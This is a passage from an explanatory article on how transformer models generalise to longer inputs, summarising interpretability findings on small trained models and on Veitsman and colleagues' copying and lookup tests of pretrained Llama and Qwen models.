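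Both kinds eventually fail as inputs get longer. In one test with 30-token inputs, the first kind got only 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 right. Replacing the activation at the last token with one from a matching 20-token input raised this to 83.6%, so the model could still apply the relations, but the stored entity had deteriorated. The models also rarely recover from a mistake. Even if each step were right 99% of the time, only 37% of 100-step chains would be entirely correct.

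A model may answer correctly on longer inputs without carrying out every step. In another task, the model must repeatedly multiply a number by the next input, add 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by 50. If the next input is 10, the result depends only on the current number's remainder after dividing by 5, so the model needs no other information about the earlier inputs. On such tasks, some models gave correct answers for long inputs although Liang and colleagues could barely detect the early intermediate results. A model can therefore handle longer inputs partly because the early tokens no longer affect the answer.

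### From small models to pretrained ones

These small models each learned one task from artificial data, and a pretrained language model may solve the same task differently. For addition, Quirke and colleagues cite an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found a mixture of lookup tables and rough estimates of size instead of a clean digit-by-digit algorithm.

The theory of length generalisation makes predictions that researchers can test in pretrained models more directly. Veitsman and colleagues did so with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave the models strings of up to 50 characters and asked them to copy the string or find the character next to a given one:

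| Task | Does the theory guarantee generalisation? | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Find what follows a character that occurs once | Yes | Fairly good |
| Find what precedes a character that occurs once | Yes | Worse |
| Find what follows the first of several copies | Yes | Poor |
| Find what follows the last of several copies | No | Poor |
| Copy a string without repeats | Yes | Good |
| Copy a string with repeats | No | Nearly perfect |

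According to the theory, looking left and looking right are equally hard. To look left, a head can find the earlier copy of a character and read the information that a previous-token head stored there about the character before it. But all the models did better when looking right. Veitsman and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, because ordinary text trains a model far more to predict what comes next. They also found stronger circuits for looking right. Fine-tuning removed the difference on the tasks where the theory guarantees generalisation.

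The theory concerns arbitrary lengths, so the models' nearly perfect copying of strings with repeats doesn't contradict it. Veitsman and colleagues therefore asked the models to copy meaningless Latin-like paragraphs of about 500 tokens. This time the models made mistakes, mainly starting at tokens that had more than one successor in the paragraph, where a simple induction circuit doesn't determine which comes next. The same models copied passages from recent research papers perfectly, so ordinary text may give them enough other clues.

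The theory covers only absolute positional encodings or none. Llama and Qwen use rotary encoding, but Veitsman and colleagues report that small rotary models follow the same pattern. They conclude that pretraining strengthens some abilities without removing the underlying limits on length. A copying circuit could therefore pass every test on 50-token strings and still depend on a method that fails on 500-token strings.
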